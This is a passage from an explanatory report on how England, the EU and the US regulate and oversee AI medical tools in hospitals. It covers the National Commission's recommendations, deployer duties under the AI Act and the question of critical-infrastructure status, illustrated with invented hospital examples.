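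| Stop a person from practising | General Medical Council and other professional regulators | Hospitals, managers and suppliers |

These powers would work fairly well against a faulty version of the X-ray tool. The MHRA could make the manufacturer correct it or stop supplying it, trusts could be alerted to recheck the affected images, and CQC could act against a trust that ignored the alert.

They are much less effective against the shared queue for CT scans. The tool is accurate, each hospital is giving acceptable care, and nobody has misused any data, so no regulator has an obvious reason to step in. The local integrated care board could try to limit extra requests through its contracts with hospitals, or pay for more scanning. But the scanners are shared by all seven hospitals in the network, including F and G, which do not use the tool. If the hospitals fall under two boards, both boards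 would have to agree.

The Health Bill would transfer NHS England's powers to the Department of Health and Social Care, so a minister might find it easier to give the same instruction to all five trusts that use the tool. Arnold & Porter add that the Bill would give the MHRA clearer powers to share information with other bodies without a separate agreement for each. That would help when the MHRA has the manufacturer's test results and CQC has the complaints from hospitals.

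### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 as an independent advisory body with no legal powers. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Of the 44 recommendations, 23 are about regulating products throughout their life, 11 are about responsibility across the health system, and 10 are about trust and transparency (Mondaq, *Regulating AI In Healthcare*).

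The Commission wants manufacturers, health care providers, professionals and regulators to have distinct responsibilities. According to HTN, the Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and providers to specify which risk controls each side will supply, partly so that frontline staff do not bear the whole burden once a product is in use. In the X-ray network, a contract could require the hospital to run the evening search for images that never reached the tool.

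A contract of this kind would settle many disputes between a hospital and its supplier, but it would do little for a third party. Even clear contracts between the manufacturer and Hospitals A to E would not mention the patients at Hospital F.

The Commission also recommends an AI readiness toolbox that providers could use to judge whether they have the staff, controls and management to use a product safely. Providers would share their methods in return for access to other providers' methods. The toolbox is less strict than a readiness test the Commission had considered, which trusts would have had to pass before using AI (HSJ's *Trusts could face 'AI readiness' test*). A hospital that assesses itself has reasons to rate itself generously, especially if it has already announced the purchase.

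Another proposal, staged authorisation, would give readiness more weight. A new product would first be used under close supervision, and would get fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and effective in practice. The MHRA compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. HTN reports that the early stage could involve partnerships with providers that can demonstrate sufficient readiness.

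The product in the earlier example, which harms one patient in every 10,000 uses, would harm 50 patients a year across 100 hospitals. If only three hospitals used it at first, it would harm 1.5 a year on average. But there would be a 22% chance that the three hospitals saw no cases in the first year, so the product could easily move to wider use with its fault undiscovered. The three are also likely to be well staffed and good with computers, so their results would be a weaker guide to how the product would perform in a small hospital with old machines, which is where many products would go next.

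The Commission wants monitoring to continue for as long as a product is in use. To make updates easier, it recommends predetermined change control plans, which the US regulator already accepts. The manufacturer describes in advance what it may change and how it will test each change. Once the regulator approves the plan, updates within it would not need fresh approval. For example, the manufacturer of the X-ray tool might get permission to retrain it on images from new machines, provided the tool still finds at least 88% of cancers at every test site.

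The last major group of proposals would strengthen enforcement. HTN mentions fines for manufacturers that break the law, and Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* mentions withdrawing approval from products that stop working effectively.

Many of these powers would still depend on whether a product is a medical device. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, a paper by the technology trade association techUK, welcomes a proposal to regulate only the medical functions of products that do several things, such as ambient voice technology. If a product both drafts letters and suggests diagnoses, the MHRA would concentrate on the diagnoses. This seems proportionate, and techUK had asked for it. However, the Annie case began with a document summary, the kind of clerical function such a rule might leave out.

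### Has the government accepted the recommendations?

Some confusion arose because the official position changed within a month. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations in September, with a notice promising a cross-government response. The *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (MHRA, 2026), published on 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations. Burges Salmon attribute the response to the MHRA, which published it, but it is the government's response.

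Acceptance has not yet changed anyone's legal powers. The government has set out ten priorities and a timetable:

| When | What the government has promised |
|---|---|
| By December 2026 | Draft guidance on change control plans |
| By spring 2027 | A consultation on which software counts as a medical device and how to classify it |
| By spring 2027 | A full plan, with responsibilities and dates for all 44 recommendations |
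| After the consultation | New regulations on definitions and classes |
| Every year after the plan | A progress report |

A programme board with members from regulators, health bodies, research organisations and the devolved administrations will meet every quarter to oversee the work.

The government's commitments are cautious, as two details in Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) show. The government has accepted that the MHRA should "explore" more enforcement powers, but has not granted them. It will also set up a working group to clarify everyone's responsibilities "within their existing statutory remits". The group could establish that a hospital, rather than its supplier, must search for missing images, but it could not create a power to manage the CT queue if none of its members already has one. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of health professions,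 has also been bringing those regulators together to discuss AI (*PSA welcomes National AI Commission report*, 2026). Such meetings can produce consistent advice but no new authority over hospitals.

The Health Bill may matter more in the long run. Arnold & Porter explain that it would allow a licensing regime in which the MHRA could assess devices itself instead of relying on approved private bodies. Later regulations would settle the details.

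According to Burges Salmon, the MHRA will explore a voluntary "master file" for general-purpose AI models and guidance on how manufacturers should document which models their products depend on. If most manufacturers took part, the MHRA could see when a triage tool and an imaging tool from different companies run on the same language model, which a hospital that buys both usually cannot see.

Hospitals may not be able to do their share. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the "capacity, skills and systems" to introduce and monitor AI safely. Mondaq expects the reforms to increase the burden on providers, who would have to collect performance data and respond to it. Clinical safety officers have fewer than three working days a year for each product, so they could not take on much more.

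### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives hospitals legal duties of their own when they use a "high-risk" system. This category includes any AI medical device that needs an outside assessment under device law. Most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients needs one, so the chest X-ray tool would be high-risk. Software that sorts patients in emergency care is on a separate list of high-risk uses. A tool that only drafts notes usually falls outside both groups.

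Article 26 of the Act requires a deployer of a high-risk system to:

- follow the manufacturer's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, stop using it and inform the manufacturer and the authorities;
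- keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The duty to stop is stronger than anything in England's clinical safety standards. The requirement also includes the word "authority", so assigning oversight to a nurse who can see that the tool is failing but needs a committee's permission to turn it off would not meet it very well.

The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs may be too short. In the invented investigation, the patient had her X-ray in March and learned of her cancer in September, so a hospital that kept only the minimum might delete the X-ray logs just as someone began to look for them. Article 26 also applies to each deployer separately, so Hospital A must monitor its own use of the tool, but nobody has to add up the CT requests from all five hospitals.

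Fines for breaking the rules on deployers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Each member state decides how far public bodies can be fined, so public hospitals may face a penalty in one country but not in another.

Manufacturers can combine most of the testing and paperwork for the AI Act with what device law already requires, but how the Act applies to some devices is still unclear. Arnold & Porter report that MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, has asked the European Commission to clarify whether a device that combines AI with ordinary rule-based software counts as AI as a whole or only in part. In December 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate reform of device law, to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of its requirements would not apply directly. As drafted, the proposal would apparently also remove hospitals' duties under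 Article 26 for those devices.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the separate list of high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay gives manufacturers and hospitals more time to prepare properly, but patients must wait at least a year longer for the protection.

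### The United States

The FDA decides whether AI devices may go on sale, inspects their manufacturers and can order the recall of a dangerous device. It does not regulate how doctors practise medicine, and it cannot tell a hospital how many radiologists should check a device's results.

The federal government's main power over hospitals comes from Medicare payments, which nearly every hospital depends on. To receive them, a hospital must meet federal conditions on safety and quality. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services could add requirements on AI to those conditions. Many hospitals show that they meet the conditions through accreditation by the Joint Commission, a private non-profit organisation.

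In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospital groups and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers local governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, safety reports, bias and staff training. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital would not lose its accreditation for ignoring it. If the Joint Commission made it an accreditation standard, the guidance would apply to thousands of hospitals without a new law, though hospitals could choose another accreditor.

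Other federal rules cover particular risks. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified health record systems have had to show users how the prediction models they supply were built and tested. This information would have been useful to buyers of the first Epic Sepsis Model. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping much of the disclosure requirement. A 2024 anti-discrimination rule required hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination caused by their decision tools.

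States license hospitals and doctors, and some have passed laws on AI. In California, an insurer may not rely on AI alone to refuse care as medically unnecessary; a licensed professional has to make that decision. California also requires providers to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical care, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. Texas has its own disclosure rules. A company with hospitals in 20 states may therefore run the same software under several sets of rules.

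The next table shows who could order actions that affect many institutions at once. "Nobody clearly" means several bodies could help, but none has an obvious power to order the action alone.

| Action | England | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a dangerous device everywhere | MHRA | FDA | A national authority, whose decision the other countries must follow unless one of them or the Commission objects |
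| Make every hospital check past results again | A national alert, for NHS providers | Nobody clearly | Depends on the national health system |
| Limit the extra CT requests from several hospitals | Nobody clearly | Nobody clearly | Depends on the national health system |
| Make a supplier send routine updates to a few hospitals first | Nobody clearly | Nobody clearly | Nobody clearly |
| Limit how many hospitals rely on one model | Nobody clearly | Nobody clearly | Nobody clearly |

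### Central, local or shared oversight

Most reform proposals give more work to a central regulator, to each hospital, or to a body that several hospitals share, such as a regional imaging network or an independent testing laboratory.

| | Central regulator | Each hospital | Shared body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of local conditions | Little | Most | Some, if its staff visit |
| Cost | One review for everyone | The same work many times over | Split between members |
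| Speed | Slow to decide, but can reach everyone at once | Can switch a product off the same day | Depends on how quickly members agree |
| Ability to see patterns | Good, if it receives the data | Poor for rare harms | Good within the group |
| Power to act | Strong over manufacturers | Strong over its own staff | Only what its members grant |

Local review is expensive for small hospitals. As an invented example, suppose reviewing one product costs £30,000. If 100 hospitals each do a review, they spend £3 million, much of it on repeating the same tests. If a shared body did the common part for £200,000 and each hospital spent £5,000 on checks only it could do, the total would be £700,000. Some evidence supports the concern about small hospitals. In a US survey by Nong and colleagues, hospitals with stronger finances were more likely to test their models. A rule that every hospital must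 do its own review could therefore leave the poorest with a choice between weak reviews and no AI.

Some oversight must stay with individual hospitals. Michigan and Emory needed very different thresholds for the same sepsis model, and neither hospital could have learned which one to use from a central test.

The evidence that checks are duplicated is mostly opinion. techUK quotes the Commission's earlier call for evidence, in which respondents wanted reform to address "existing duplication and fragmented oversight". Two-thirds of industry respondents said the present framework restricts innovation. The respondents chose to take part, and many would save money under lighter rules. They may well be right, but nobody appears to have measured how much of the checking is duplicated. A second check that tests something different, such as whether radiologists see the flags, is not a duplicate even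 if it uses a similar form.

Delay also harms patients. In the CT example, the X-ray tool found 13 more cancers in 26 weeks, or one every two weeks, so a review that held it back for 12 weeks would delay about six diagnoses. If the review had a one in ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise harm 100 patients, it would prevent ten cases of harm on average and be worth the wait, but at one in fifty it would prevent only two. Regulators seldom know this probability. They also hear more about harm from faulty products than about harm from delay, because a patient harmed by a faulty product may complain, while a patient whose cancer a delayed product would have caught cannot know this.

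Some evidence supports shared bodies. Ramsay and colleagues found that shared expertise within England's imaging networks helped hospitals introduce AI for chest diagnostics. But no study seems to have compared patients' outcomes under central, local and shared oversight.

Overseers may also lack independence. In the United States, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI proposed a national network of assurance laboratories to test products. Some members of Congress objected in 2024 that large companies could influence the tests their smaller competitors had to pass. Companies in England already monitor AI for hospitals. The head of one, Newton's Tree, told the MHRA that performance can change once systems are in routine use. This is consistent with other evidence in the field, but the company has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells monitoring.

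Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* argues that the biggest risk is poorly defined responsibility, not shared responsibility itself. This seems right for the X-ray network. A regional body could test the tool once, pool results from all five hospitals and forecast the demand for scans, while each hospital kept the power to switch the tool off. This would work only if there were also an agreement on what happens when forecast demand exceeds the number of slots. Without one, the regional body could predict a backlog but would have to raise it with five chief executives.

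### Should health AI count as critical infrastructure?

Device law mainly addresses the risk a product poses to an individual patient. A note-taking tool may look low-risk on that basis, even if half the hospitals in a country would struggle without it. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* proposes that health systems plan for failures of widely used AI much as public health authorities plan for emergencies.

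Financial regulation offers a possible model. Since January 2025, UK financial regulators have been able to set rules for "critical third parties", outside suppliers that the Treasury designates because their failure could threaten the financial system. The rules depend on what a supplier sells and how many institutions rely on it. Hospital trusts in England have duties under cyber security law as operators of essential services, but those duties do not make a regulator responsible for the accuracy of the AI that trusts buy.

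A similar regime for health AI would need a register of which hospitals use which products, and which models those products run on. A regulator could then require the supplier of a heavily used model to release updates in stages, starting with a few hospitals, to report serious faults quickly and to help hospitals rehearse working without the model. Nobody now has the power to require staged updates, which would have caught the CrowdStrike fault before it spread. The regime would not limit how many hospitals rely on one model.

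The evidence for the danger is stronger than the evidence for the proposed remedy. The CrowdStrike outage showed that one supplier can disrupt hundreds of hospitals in a morning, but there is no evidence yet that designating AI suppliers would prevent or shorten such failures. Emergency planning is also better suited to an outage, which everyone notices, than to a model that misses cancers without anyone noticing. Designation could even increase the dependence it is meant to control, if hospitals took it as official approval and smaller suppliers could not afford to comply.
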